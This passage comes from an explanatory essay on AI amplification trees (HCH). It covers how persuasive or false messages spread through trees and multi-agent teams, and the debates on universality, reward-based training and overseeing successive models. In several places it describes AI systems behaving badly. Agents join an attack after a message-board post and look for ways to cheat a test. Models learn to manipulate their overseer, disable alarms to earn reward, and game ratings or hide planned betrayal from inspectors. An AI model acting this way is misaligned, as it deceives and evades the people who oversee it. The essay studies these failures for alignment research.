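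The point about reflexes bears most directly on the spread of messages. Prices and startups are evidence about how well a group coordinates, not about whether it spreads false claims. Shared values remove a reason to lie, but they do not make a reader better at recognising a false warning. A reader who knows that every sender is a well-meaning copy of himself may even be less suspicious than an employee reading a rival department's memo.

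Abundant labour is a better reason for hope, because a tree could use it for checking. One participant suggested that 90% or 99% of the work could go into incentives, monitoring and teaching the nodes to reason well. Wentworth answered that the tree would have to do all that work itself, and that this seemed about as hard as the alignment problem. Wei Dai was not very sure of his own position and was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, but he thought Wentworth had still not explained why shared values and unlimited free labour would not overcome the problems of human organisations.

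Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, added that designers could develop a sophisticated protocol once and give it to every copy. Wentworth accepted this advantage but thought people should already be testing such protocols on human groups. Shah also thought size could help. After 100 rounds of training in which each node asks two subqueries, the model approximates a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, which could use strategies that no human organisation can. Wentworth countered that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

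In the simple model with two subqueries per node, a rare bad message becomes rarer as the tree gets deeper if s is below 0.5, and more common if s is above 0.5. At s = 0.4, a message that starts at one bottom node in a million almost never gets through 100 levels. At s = 0.6, the chance that it reaches the root is about 56%. Distillation changes this because the designers never run the whole tree. A trained model might not learn to reproduce a message that appears in one answer in a million, but it probably would learn one that appears in half of them. Shah agreed that selection among messages could become a major problem, but he did not think there was good real-world evidence that it alone would make teams of agents not worthwhile.

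### Checking messages against experiment

Another participant asked about putting the humans in a science lab, where they could test many of the subanswers by experiment. The participant suspected that HCH is especially vulnerable to persuasive messages because the humans in it rarely check their beliefs against the world.

Wentworth said that he would be much more optimistic about a tree that could run experiments. He expected copies of himself to watch for this kind of selection and, if they had no laboratory, to spend much of their effort on staying grounded. He was not confident they would succeed, and he was far more pessimistic about most other people. He also distrusted his own optimism, because most people probably believe that copies of themselves would avoid the failures of ordinary institutions, and most of them are probably wrong. Experiments would not remove the reflexes either.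 People avoid tests they expect to fail, and they blame somebody else's subanswer when a prediction goes wrong.

In the model, how often a tree checks its messages matters as much as how strict the checks are. Suppose b = 10 and s = 0.3, so a false message becomes three times as common at each level. A check at every level stops the growth if it catches more than two-thirds of the false messages. If the tree checks only at every third level, false messages become 27 times as common between checks, so each check must catch more than 96% of them.

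A check can stop only the claims it can test. An engineer can measure the flow through a cooling pump, but no laboratory can quickly test a philosophical argument or a warning about something that may happen in thirty years. A tree that tested everything else would leave those messages with an advantage over the ones it could refute.

### False claims among language-model agents

Teams of language-model agents that read what others on the team have written give some evidence about pass-on rates. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, used the same product formula as the simple model, including the independence assumption, and added a probability δ that an agent drops a false claim in each round of conversation. A rare claim starts to spread when β·ρ > δ, where β is the chance that one agent's claim makes a reader adopt it, and ρ is the largest eigenvalue (in absolute value)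 of the matrix that records who reads whom. In a strict tree where replies only move upward, ρ is zero because no agent's words come back to it. Their threshold therefore applies to groups that talk in loops and not to such a tree, where growth comes from branching.

To measure the spread, the researchers built teams of agents in six software frameworks. They gave the first agent in each team a plausible but outdated notice about the relocation of a data source, then counted the agents that repeated or relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually did so, even in some teams that included a reviewer. The fitted values of β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92, depending on how the agents were connected. If parents in a tree picked up false claims at even the lowest of these rates, the claims would become more common toward the top whenever each node asked three or more subqueries.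 However, the researchers put a plausible notice in the first agent's system-level instructions. Agents may be less likely to accept a strange claim in another agent's reply.

How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks where a manager hands out work and collects the results, an error that started with the manager reached 100% of the agents. An error that started with a worker reached 15.9% in one framework and 9.7% in the other. The lower figures are closer to Wentworth's case, because his message has to travel up from a worker. The results suggest that a parent can block many errors from below, but that an error in a high node can easily affect everything beneath it.

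Xie and colleagues also tested a software layer that split each message into single claims and compared them with claims it had already confirmed. In its stricter settings, it also looked up outside evidence for uncertain claims. The layer prevented the error from taking hold in at least 89% of runs. This gives some support to the proposal for regular checks, at least for factual claims that a program can look up.

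Agents can also spread errors when nobody is trying to deceive them. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this with three open-weight models on questions about common sense, ethics and facts. They ran debates among three copies of the same model and gave one or more of them a false passage as extra information. They compared the debates with an independent majority vote, in which three copies answered without talking to each other and the same number had read the passage. When one copy had read it, debate was never significantly better than the independent vote, and on the ethics questions, debates settled by voting were 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate. When two or three copies had read it, debate often did better than the independent vote, by as much as 24 points.

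The false answer spread because the misinformed agent disagreed with the others more often and sometimes spoke last, not because it was unusually persuasive. When uninformed agents disagreed with it, they switched to its answer no more often than to any other dissenting peer's. The group adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first. Part of this gap arose because some debates took the last speaker's answer as the group's. A parent in an amplification tree has the same power over its children's answers.

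True information often spread better than false information. On the common-sense questions, correctly informing one agent gave the group 48% to 81% of the benefit of informing all three, while misinforming one agent did only 25% to 28% of the harm of misinforming all three. The gap was smaller on factual questions, and one model showed none. Such an advantage could protect a deep tree, because it would compound at every level. But the models could often answer these questions without help, and the advantage may shrink when a node has no independent way to judge a claim.

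Writing the false passages in the style of propaganda, rumour or conspiracy theory changed the odds of a wrong answer by no more than about a third. False passages about other questions usually lowered a single agent's accuracy by at most 6 points, although one model lost 19 points on the ethics questions. This is mildly reassuring about Wentworth's example, since an urgent message for the root is irrelevant to most of the nodes that handle it. But the experiment measured whether a passage changed an agent's answer, and an agent could answer its own question correctly and still forward the message.

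Becker and colleagues tried two simple defences. When all three agents had read the false passage, a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting, and it didn't measurably lower accuracy when the information was true. A verifier agent that listed unsupported claims after the others had answered but before the vote never helped, and it lowered accuracy by 7 or 8 points for two of the models on the ethics questions. All the debates used passages that two AI judges had confirmed as misleading. On the common-sense and ethics questions, passages without that confirmation did a third to a seventh as much damage to a single agent, so ordinary mistakes would probably do less harm than these results suggest.

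A central coordinator may also keep errors from spreading. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. It reported an error amplification factor of 17.2 for teams whose members worked separately and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator that checked their work. These factors come from records of how the agents worked, and do not mean that final answers were wrong 17 times as often. The members who worked separately exchanged no messages, so the comparison is better evidence that checking helps than that persuasive text spreads.

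In all these tests, agents received claims directly from other agents or in their instructions. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) adds private memories and published articles that agents can later find by searching. In an amplification tree, a shared library like this would let a false claim reach distant branches without passing through any parent.

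*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents dropped other work to join an attack on the company Hugging Face after one agent posted a result on a shared message board. These agents were not arranged in a tree, and many were already looking for ways to cheat on a test, so the message did not have to persuade a chain of honest parents.

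## Does the whole become an optimizer that exploits its parts?

People who worry about internally generated adversarial inputs often describe the amplification tree as an optimizer that attacks its own parts. That description can mean any of three things:

- The tree contains a search. Somewhere inside it, nodes produce several candidates, compare them and keep the best.
- The tree as a whole steers toward an outcome. If something blocks one way of reaching the outcome, the tree's output changes and reaches it another way.
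- The tree steers toward making its own components fail.

We can usually find out whether a tree contains a search by reading its messages. In the reactor example, the messages would include ten thousand drafts and a ranking. A search is harder to spot when it runs across many nodes, each of which only answers a question like "What would happen if we did this?" After distillation, there may be no messages to read.

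We need an experiment to show that the tree steers toward an outcome. Suppose it keeps recommending reactors with a certain cooling system, and engineers tell it that the parts for that system are unavailable. If it returns a different design that is just as safe, it is steering toward safety, or toward something the evaluator wrongly rates as safe. A tree that only calculates a design's failure rate does not steer in this sense, because it reports a high rate without looking for a safer design.

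Showing that a tree steers toward making its components fail is harder, because ordinary selection has similar results. Suppose the evaluator skips its checks whenever a safety case mentions an independent board, and engineers repair this weakness. Selection from a fixed source of drafts will now favour drafts that exploit whatever weakness remains, but the source will produce the same kinds of drafts as before. If new drafts start to contain phrases that fool the repaired evaluator, something in the tree is adapting to the evaluator's weaknesses. If the tree uses such phrases even when an honest draft would score just as high, the high score doesn't fully explain why it fools the evaluator.

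Best-of-n selection and the spread of persuasive messages suggest that trees contain searches that favour bad inputs, but neither requires the tree to adapt to its components. Raychev and colleagues came closer to showing such adaptation when they trained story-writing models whose stories changed to suit the judge while the gold judge's rating of them fell. However, their experiment trained one model against one judge and did not involve a tree of well-meaning nodes.

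### Yudkowsky's argument about good parts and bad wholes

Yudkowsky's 2018 critique starts from the premise, which he expected Christiano to accept, that a system need not have the properties of its parts. He illustrated it with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment. A man who speaks only English follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols, and his replies convince people outside that someone in the room understands Chinese. Searle concluded that the system does not understand Chinese, but Yudkowsky thinks it can, even though the man does not. If so, the system need not share the man's preferences either. For example, if the room orders dinner in Chinese, the man's taste in food doesn't affect the order.

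So anyone who thinks that a tree of good people will behave well needs a further premise, most obviously that the people will notice if the tree is doing something bad and stop it. Yudkowsky argued that they can do this only if they understand what the tree is doing. When he asked Christiano what a large tree would look like before a model learned to imitate it, Christiano described people who each live for a single day and route messages to one another, none of whom understands the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". If good people operate the parts of a computer without knowing what it computes, their goodness does not affect the program. Permission to break the rules would not help, because they would not know when to break them.

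Yudkowsky's example was Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses information about second derivatives without calculating the full table of them. He chose it because no everyday metaphor explains it well enough for an engineer to use it. He considered a system of people who know only arithmetic in the morning and can learn algebra by the evening. He could not see how such a system would invent the method unless its members were mechanically running a program much smarter than themselves, in which case none of them could tell whether the program was using the method for good or evil.

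The program might also exploit the people running it. Yudkowsky suggested that a very large tree could implement a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly keeps the most successful candidates and makes altered copies of them. If candidates succeed by winning the approval of the people in the tree, he expected the search to find ones that hack those people.

A small change to the reactor example shows how this could happen. Suppose ten of the ten thousand drafts contain the sentence that stops the evaluator from checking figures, and these ten outscore all the others. The tree keeps the best hundred drafts. Nodes then revise each one a hundred times, changing the design but not the rest of the text. In the second generation, a thousand drafts contain the sentence. They take all hundred places, so every draft in the third generation contains it. If revisions sometimes alter the wording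 too, later generations can contain phrases that work even better. The drafts adapt to the evaluator's weakness, although the nodes that revise them may never have examined what the sentence does.

The argument's first step, that good parts do not guarantee a good whole, is hard to dispute. The claim about understanding is less certain. No engineer understands every part of an airliner, but engineers can build a safe one if some understand the individual parts and others understand how the parts fit together. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed mainly about whether a tree can work like this or has to run programs that nobody in it understands.

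### What Christiano's case rests on

Christiano based his argument on the claim that a system becomes misaligned because of specific optimization pressures inside it, not on the claim that good parts make a good whole. His plan was to start with weak agents that do no "problematic optimization" internally, combine them in a way that adds capability without adding any such optimization, and repeat. If both conditions hold, the final system will be free of it too.

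Christiano conceded that Yudkowsky's genetic algorithm would break this chain, so his case depends on people being able to divide difficult work into pieces that they understand. If inventing Hessian-free optimization can be divided this way, the tree can do it without running a mysterious program. Christiano proposed finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, then testing them. He thought that experiments could cover tasks that seemed to him even harder than inventing the method, but he did not know which tasks Yudkowsky would consider harder.

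Christiano's reply does not define problematic optimization, so nobody can check whether a particular step introduces it. Comparing five honest drafts seems harmless, and breeding drafts for approval over many generations does not, but most of what a useful tree does would fall in between. In the same exchange, he listed the need to better understand which forms of optimization cause trouble as one of the difficulties his approach still faced.

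Yudkowsky also questioned the comparison with AlphaGo, the Go-playing predecessor of AlphaZero. The rules of Go determine who has won, and AlphaGo's search cannot change them. An amplification tree has no such outside standard, because its judges are more copies of the same component. Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a human think for an arbitrarily long time. He did not consider this a strong objection, because he expected even humans with little time each to converge eventually on good enough answers. But the lack of an outside standard makes it possible for a tree to exploit its own judges.

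### How well-meaning people could start the process

A tree might start to optimize for approval without anyone writing a genetic algorithm. In 2018, alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong described one way this could happen. H gives the same question to several copies of the model, each with different information or a different random seed, and stops as soon as one returns a plan that H likes. Distillation then produces a model that is good at quickly finding plans H will accept. Armstrong thought that after a few more rounds, the model could become extremely good at manipulating H, who by then would have only manipulative helpers to investigate with.

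The effect could build up quickly. Suppose 1% of the model's answers are manipulative and H accepts manipulative answers at twice the rate of honest ones. If each new model exactly reproduces the mixture of accepted answers, the odds of a manipulative answer double every round. The share of manipulative answers reaches 14% after four rounds and 91% after ten. This assumes that H never becomes harder to manipulate. H could look for signs of manipulation, but Armstrong pointed out that doing so also selects for models that seem honest, and a corrupt model might be better at seeming honest than an honest one.

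In another of Armstrong's scenarios, the person at a node starts the manipulation on purpose. Armstrong imagines being the H at a low level and distrusting the people above him, who might ignore important details of his task. With good intentions, he asks his helpers to find phrases that will persuade those people, and he tests the phrases on himself. The next model then learns to manipulate from his behaviour. This is a much clearer case of steering toward component failure than best-of-n selection, because somebody in the tree is deliberately looking for the weaknesses of other nodes.

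The scenario requires H to be willing to manipulate people. Choosing a scrupulous H would make that less likely, but perhaps not by enough. A commenter in a later discussion of HCH noted that people with far more resources may act differently, even if their values stay the same. Someone who would never deceive a colleague in ordinary life might do it to prevent a catastrophe, if a huge tree let them easily see both the catastrophe and a way to deceive.

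Armstrong thought designers could easily patch both his scenarios. He worried more about relying on patches at all, because failing to find another hole is poor evidence that there are none.

### Telling people not to run arbitrary programs

In his 2020 overview of alignment proposals, Hubinger was fairly sceptical of arguments that HCH would be misaligned. He reasoned that HCH is only a group of humans, and designers can instruct them not to do things like run arbitrary Turing machines (in effect, arbitrary computer programs). He thought there was a strong case that a group given such instructions would be aligned.

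A commenter mostly agreed but thought the argument relied heavily on the instruction. Human society is also a group of humans, and it often does things the commenter could not imagine any single intelligent person deciding to do. If ordinary combinations of people are this unpredictable, a real HCH might be dangerous in unpredictable ways too.

The instruction would stop a node from deliberately running a program it does not understand, such as a genetic algorithm. But in Yudkowsky's bureaucracy, a node might see only a rule and a few symbols, and have no idea that it is part of a program. Nodes that see less of the content are less able to notice. One critic of Christiano's scheme argued that meta-execution, a way of running a tree in which nodes rarely see the content they handle, can run any program. The instruction also does not prevent selection among messages, which needs no program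 and happens whenever people choose what to pass on.

David Udell, a philosophy PhD student, proposed a wider version of the instruction in 2022. During training, H would follow a rulebook that forbids, among other things, open-ended searches over possible computations. Udell argued that ordinary human thought has produced few ideas that corrupt people, so a tree that sticks to human styles of thought should come across few of them, while a search over all possible texts would be far more dangerous. A commenter replied that the model may not keep to the rulebook, because it could face a situation where the reasons for breaking a rule are stronger than any in training. The training data would not cover that case, so some models would follow the rule and others would break it.

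These instructions are easy to give and probably remove some of the worst searches, so a tree that follows them is safer than one that will run anything. But they make the tree less capable if some problems can only be solved with programs that nobody in it understands. Yudkowsky suspected that many important problems are of this kind.

### One trusted system or many untrusted ones

The trained imitators in a tree could also be dangerous themselves. Yudkowsky argued that imitating a person exactly can take more ability than outperforming that person. For example, a program that beats Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Go master, would be easier to build than one that plays so much like him that scholars cannot tell the difference. So an AI that can imitate a day of human thought well enough to be safe in a huge bureaucracy would have to be very powerful, and somebody would have to make sure it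 was imitating faithfully and not inserting messages of its own.

He thought designers would have to either trust one powerful AI to imitate people, or combine many powerful AIs that they mostly do not trust. He saw little point in the first option, because anyone who knew how to make such an AI trustworthy could use the same method to align a powerful AI directly. For the second, he recalled a scheme Christiano had once described to him, in which designers train a million varied predictors in the hope that at least one has no goal except to predict H faithfully. When the predictors disagree, the designers ask the real H and discard the ones that were wrong.

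Yudkowsky estimated how many answers from real people this would take. Suppose the tree sends a quadrillion messages, and corrupting a billion of them is enough to change its final answer. A dishonest predictor then needs to move only about one part in a million of its probability from real messages to fake ones. Each comparison with a real person lowers its odds, relative to an honest predictor, by a factor of about 1 − 10⁻⁶. Reducing them to one in a thousand takes

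ln(1000) × 10⁶ ≈ 7 million comparisons.

With a million predictors, about a thousand could gain a thousandfold advantage through lucky bets, which raises the number of comparisons to about 14 million. Each comparison takes one person a day of thought, so all of them would take roughly 56,000 person-years at 250 days a year. Yudkowsky suspected that the designers might have to repeat this work for every bad predictor.

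He said he would become interested in amplification if someone could meet a list of conditions. AIs must become able to learn the imitations before other, unaligned AIs end the world. The imitations must stay as good as the people they copy, despite their errors. In combination, they must be capable enough to carry out what he called a pivotal act, and the good values of the parts must actually control what the whole does. If the scheme relies on untrusted AIs, he added further conditions:

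- It cannot require a table listing the probability of every possible message, or a trusted AI as judge unless someone explains where that judge comes from.
- It should need only about 100 trustworthy people. The alternative is a credible way to organise a mostly untrusted crowd into an institution that people can trust.
- It should slow the system down by a factor of about 20, not a million.

Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable, and thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the approach. He was less worried about needing a million people, which he did not think would rule out the scheme. His best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, removing each bad predictor would take only a small fixed number of comparisons. But he had also become pessimistic about using large collections of predictors, partly because a million predictors would not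 be enough.

Christiano preferred to have a more capable overseer watch each model as it trains. The overseer would be an amplified version of the previous model, so trust would build up from one round to the next. This is his answer to the objection that the tree is unnecessary, because the tree would provide the trusted overseer. The overseer would need to recognise actions chosen for a harmful side effect, and someone would need a way to find situations in which the model would behave badly. Christiano said that if either task proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

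### Universality

An overseer can miss things even if it is more capable than the model it oversees. For example, if a model writes a story by copying from an obscure book, the overseer may not find the book among millions of others, although the model has information about where the passages came from. *Towards formalizing universality* (Christiano, 2019) gives a preliminary definition of a property intended to prevent such failures. Roughly, a tree has the property if it knows whatever any sufficiently simple computation knows, including the computations inside the tree. A process inside such a tree should not be able to trick it, because the tree would also know about the trick.

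Let C be any computation, and let A[C] be a question-answering system, such as a tree, whose resources depend on C. We find out what A[C] believes by asking it. C might not answer questions, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of inferring its beliefs from what it does. For example, we can assume that a chess program is trying to win and work out what it must believe about the position. But the inference must not supply knowledge that C lacks. A program that answers "yes" to everything does not believe Fermat's Last Theorem just because it says "yes" when asked about it.

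Christiano then compares the two sets of beliefs from an observer's point of view. Let 𝔼 stand for the observer's expectations, 𝔼¹ for those of A[C], and 𝔼² for those that we ascribe to C. A[C] epistemically dominates C if, for every bounded quantity X and every simple enough property Φ of the two sets of beliefs,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

This means that the observer's best estimate of X is what they expect A[C] to believe about X, whatever they learn about the two sets of beliefs. The family of systems A[·] is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every computation C, under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to C.

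Christiano's example is a computation C that proposes a computer design with a hidden backdoor that an attacker could use to take control. If the backdoor will work, a universal tree will know about it and can reject the design. In the formula, X is 1 if the backdoor works and 0 otherwise. Suppose the observer learns that C assigns a 95% probability to the backdoor working and the tree assigns 5%. Under dominance, the observer's estimate must be 5%, because the tree has already taken into account any good reason C had for its estimate.

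The definition would be less useful if the tree had to be vastly larger than the computation. Christiano hoped that, for some constant k, an idealized tree with a budget of kn would dominate any such tree with a budget of n. He also considered how a tree might learn what an opaque program knows. Suppose C tries many programs on old questions, keeps one that predicts the answers well, and uses it on new questions. If the program works by deduction from a few rules, a tree that sees the old questions can check that the rules explain the answers, conclude that the rules are probably true, and follow the deductions itself. This is harder when the program reasons in an unfamiliar way. Christiano was most worried about programs that work well for no reason people can recognise. Yudkowsky expected a tree to run such programs without understanding them.

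Searching over proposals makes dominance harder to achieve. Even if an evaluator dominates each process that writes a draft, a search over enough drafts may find one that fools it. Christiano responded by applying the definition of dominance to the whole computation, including the selection. That is the right comparison, but it requires the evaluator to be better informed than a search over a million drafts, not just than the author of one.

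### Objections to universality

Dominance depends on whom the observer would trust, so it does not guarantee that the tree is right. Rohin Shah pointed out that the definition allows a tree to base beliefs on convincing but invalid arguments, as long as the observer would find them convincing too. This is a serious gap for a property meant to protect people from persuasive bad inputs. In the comments on *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano considered a design that exploits a predictable flaw in the tree's reasoning. He said the tree would know about the flaw, so if it still reasoned that way, it would in some sense be endorsing the result. That reply works for a deliberate policy, such as accepting a certain risk, but not for a node that has read a message that stops it from thinking clearly.

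A commenter pointed out that the definition is also too strict. If the observer has just thought of a random number, the equation holds only if the tree knows that number. Christiano agreed that a better definition would not require the tree to know every fact the observer knows. He suspected that it would have to specify when a belief is justified, which philosophers have studied at length but not resolved well enough for his purposes.

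Hubinger raised a different problem: a model might search for ways to betray its overseers and store the results in its weights, like a table of prepared responses. The finished table does no reasoning, so it may contain no beliefs about betrayal for the overseer to discover. Christiano accepted that the overseer should dominate the training process that produced the table as well as the table itself. Even then, an overseer that knows everything the model currently knows might not predict every delayed failure. For example, a model could follow the rule "behave well until someone factors this enormous number" without knowing whether anyone ever will.

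The biggest difficulty for amplification trees is that universality depends on the security it is supposed to provide. Christiano did not think any of his candidate systems would be universal if the humans in them could read arbitrary text, because complex inputs would probably make those humans behave badly. He wanted to restrict each human to a small set of inputs on which they behave reasonably. But that restriction also removes knowledge that people can only use when they read longer texts, so the tree would no longer be universal from the point of view of someone with that knowledge. He also thought a team might behave badly on some exotic inputs even if each member read only safe ones.

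### Using the tree to check itself

In a companion post, Christiano described how a universal tree could look for harmful optimization in its own work. Before the tree returns an answer, a filter reads the record of how the tree reached it. The filter looks for the best argument that something went wrong, then judges whether the record is unacceptable in light of that argument. It runs this check three times, and if the majority verdict is that the record is unacceptable, the tree returns an error symbol instead of the answer. The nodes that do the checking treat the record as untrusted, and their own answers go through the same kind of filter.

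Suppose an unfiltered tree with a budget of n turns malicious with probability ε, independently each time, and each check needs a budget of kn. Each check then turns malicious with probability about kε. A malicious answer gets through only if at least two of the three checks turn malicious, which happens with probability about 3(kε)². If ε is one in a million and k is 100, this probability is 3 in 100 million, so malicious answers become at least 33 times rarer.

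The calculation relies on the failures being independent, and a majority vote does not help against a message that makes most copies of the checker fail. For such cases, Christiano hoped that a malicious process running on top of well-meaning humans must have some basis for expecting its attack to succeed. If the filtered tree is universal with respect to that process, the tree will have the same information and can reject the answer. This works for an attack that some process in the tree has planned, like the phrases that Armstrong's distrustful H tests on himself. It is less clear that it works for a message that spread or won a ranking by chance, because there may then be no plan for the filter to discover. Shah, who summarised the post in 2020, said he did not understand it well and wanted a more concrete example of how malicious optimization could arise on top of humans who are secure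 on a small set of inputs.

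## Training by imitation and training by reward

The searches discussed so far all take place while a tree is answering a question. Distillation can add another, because training a model is a search for parameter settings that score well. Designers can score the model on how closely it copies the amplified system or on how highly the amplified system rates its answers. Only the second method rewards answers that fool the amplified system into rating them highly.

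Hubinger wrote the score for imitation as a loss, which training makes as small as possible:

L = 𝔼ₓ[‖M(x) − Amp(M)(x)‖].

Here x is a training question, and the double bars denote the distance between the model's answer and the amplified system's answer. The loss is the average distance, which is zero when M answers exactly as Amp(M) does. A phrase that would impress H therefore lowers the loss only if Amp(M) would have used it too.

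In training by reward, or reinforcement learning, M answers a question, Amp(M) rates the answer, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Christiano gave the example of someone who wants an AI to protect a computer system and rewards it whenever no attack seems to have happened. Training may then produce a model that disables the alarms. Hubinger calls the version of amplification that uses ratings "approval-based" and notes that it gives M a direct incentive to fool H.

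In the reactor tree, suppose one in a thousand of Amp(M)'s safety cases contains the sentence that stops H from checking the figures. A model that imitates Amp(M) perfectly will use the sentence in one case in a thousand too. Now suppose training uses H's ratings, with a KL penalty of strength β to keep the model near its starting point. The best policy then gives each answer y the probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β),

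where π₀ is the starting model and R is the rating. If all other answers get the same rating and the sentence adds 5β to it, the sentence's share rises from 0.1% to 13%. If it adds 10β, the share is 96%.

The choice of score also changes what the tree becomes after many rounds. In the ideal limit, imitation leads to HCH, which contains only humans. Training on ratings instead leads to a tree in which humans alternate with models, and each model maximises the approval of the part of the tree below it. Hubinger thought it would be quite difficult to guarantee that such a tree is safe, since models could be gaming their ratings at every level. He noted that the limit can still be HCH if H rates an answer by its distance from what H would have done before seeing it.

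### Ought's move to factored evaluation

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested whether people can answer hard questions by splitting them up. At first, participants divided a task, delegated the pieces and assembled the results, which Ought called factored generation. In March 2019 it switched to factored evaluation, in which participants split up the work of judging an answer. For example, instead of listing the nouns in a sentence, a participant decides whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer.

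Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains the switch partly on practical grounds. Checking a Sudoku is easier than solving one, experts who already give good answers can supply them directly, and generation needed extremely large trees. Another reason is that, in distillation, a model that cannot copy its demonstrator exactly needs some measure of which near misses are better. Changing one character of the reactor tree's answer, "1 in 12,500", gives the wrong answer "1 in 92,500", while "0.008%" means the same thing as the original but shares almost no characters with it. An evaluator can tell the wrong answer from the equivalent one, but a demonstration alone does not specify how.

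Ought tested evaluation with a judge who could read at most 650 characters and had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album. Two experts had read the whole review, and one of them was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question started a new contest with a different judge. The only guarantee was that nobody could lie about quotations from the text. One tree ran for more than two months, with 22 participants working on 195 assignments, and never produced an answer at the root. Ought concluded that it had not yet shown the method to be reliable.

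In January 2020, Ought reported that participants could reject some invalid arguments by finding an implausible step. But they disagreed so much about which steps were valid that the method was brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. Shah noted in the Alignment Newsletter that a convincing result would have to hold against every malicious strategy, and human experts may not find the best ones, so Ought gave the malicious expert extra advantages. Training by reward would put similar pressure on an evaluator, over far more attempts. These were early experiments with people, but they gave little reason to think the evaluator would withstand that pressure.

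### Reward for answers, or only for oversight

Shah had explained that factored generation goes with imitation in the distillation step, while factored evaluation goes with reinforcement learning. This prompted Wei Dai and Hubinger to discuss how much of the training could safely use reward.

Wei Dai had already asked Christiano why amplification needed reward at all. People generally use reward because they have no demonstrator, because ratings are easier to get than demonstrations, or because they want to exceed the demonstrator. None of these reasons seemed to apply when Amp(M) could demonstrate answers at the desired level. William Saunders replied that, with limited computation, finding an answer the overseer approves of may be much easier than imitating the overseer. Christiano did not see how the scheme could compete without reinforcement learning, unless reinforcement learning turned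 out to add nothing. He thought that giving it up might be a far greater handicap than a tenfold slowdown, and he had elsewhere considered a tenfold slowdown almost certainly fatal.

Hubinger was more sceptical of abandoning imitation. In his scheme, M learns to answer by imitating Amp(M), while an amplified earlier model separately inspects M's internals for signs of an attack. Training rewards M for being transparent to this inspector. Wei Dai was much more optimistic about this scheme, because only the inspection could be gamed. But he believed that Christiano and Ought planned to use reward for the answers too. Many different flaws in the evaluation of answers could then still be exploited, however good the inspection was.

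Hubinger and Wei Dai also discussed whether the inspection should be an objective or a constraint. An objective would give M a higher score the more the inspector approves, while a constraint would require M to satisfy the inspector but give it nothing for further approval. Hubinger first suggested that a constraint might reduce the pressure to exploit the inspector's mistakes. When Wei Dai asked what would then provide the reward, Hubinger answered that M could maximise its accuracy in predicting Amp(M).

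Hubinger ultimately did not recommend the constraint. He expected transparency to be so hard to achieve that training should push strongly toward it. He also doubted that removing the reward for gaming would prevent gaming. A trained model may be a "mesa-optimizer", meaning that it searches for ways to reach some goal of its own, and he thought many such models would have goals that gaming would help them reach, whatever the training rewarded. He preferred to look for a general solution such as myopia, where a model chooses its output by a fixed standard, like closeness to HCH, and ignores the output's consequences.

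A constraint weakens the pressure to deceive the inspector, because a model that already passes gains nothing from deceiving more persuasively. With an objective, the pressure continues after the model has passed. But even under a constraint, training discards only the models that fail, so it keeps a model that fools the inspector as readily as an honest one. Hubinger acknowledges in his 2020 overview that training directly on oversight may produce obfuscated models that satisfy the overseer without meeting its standard.

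### Whether an earlier model can oversee the next

Hubinger's scheme needs an overseer that can keep up with the model as it trains. He proposed that if an attack takes at least r training steps to develop, Amp(Mᵢ) should inspect the models from Mᵢ₊₁ to Mᵢ₊ᵣ₋₁, and the designers should retrain from just before the attack began. Wei Dai found it odd that a slower attack would make the overseer inspect a longer sequence. Hubinger replied that a binary search could find the last model for which oversight works. For a thousand models, this takes about ten inspections if oversight never recovers after it first fails.

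Hubinger wanted the overseer to approve only models it could verify were transparent and to send back any it was unsure about, so it would not have to recognise every attack. He admitted that how to do this was still very much an open question. Wei Dai thought a strong argument would have to list every possible class of attack and show how the overseer catches each one.

Much of their disagreement concerned the training process. Hubinger expected it to be much dumber than the model, so he worried more about attacks that the model devised. Wei Dai answered that a dumb process with enough computation could eventually find every attack, and that future training methods might not be dumb. Hubinger accepted this but assumed that training would remain slow and continuous, so an amplified earlier model could always oversee the current one. For the first models, he relied on humans with good tools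 for reading a model's internals. Wei Dai was not convinced that progress had to be gradual. He argued that people sometimes see where a series of improvements is heading and jump straight to the end, and that a training algorithm with added pattern recognition might do the same. Hubinger said he would be fairly surprised if future methods weren't smooth.

An attack on a Go program supports Wei Dai's point about what a dumb process can find. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes how an opponent that started with random parameters learned to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The opponent didn't have to become a better player than KataGo in general, and it was winning decisively after as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time, or 6% against a hardened version.

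Smooth training would still help an overseer that can recognise the problem. In the reactor calculation, the share of answers with the harmful sentence rises gradually as the reward outweighs the penalty. An overseer that reads a hundred answers will probably see none with the sentence when the share is 0.1%, but about thirteen when it reaches 13%, before the sentence takes over. If the sentence fools the overseer too, gradual change gives it more chances to make the same mistake. The amplified previous model still consists of H and close relatives of the model in training, so the two are likely to share weaknesses. The continuity assumption therefore addresses the danger that a model outgrows its overseer, but it doesn't remove the weaknesses they share.

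### Bad inputs that imitation keeps and adds

A model trained purely by imitation still inherits H's bad inputs, because it has a lower loss if the sentence about the independent board misleads it than if it doesn't.

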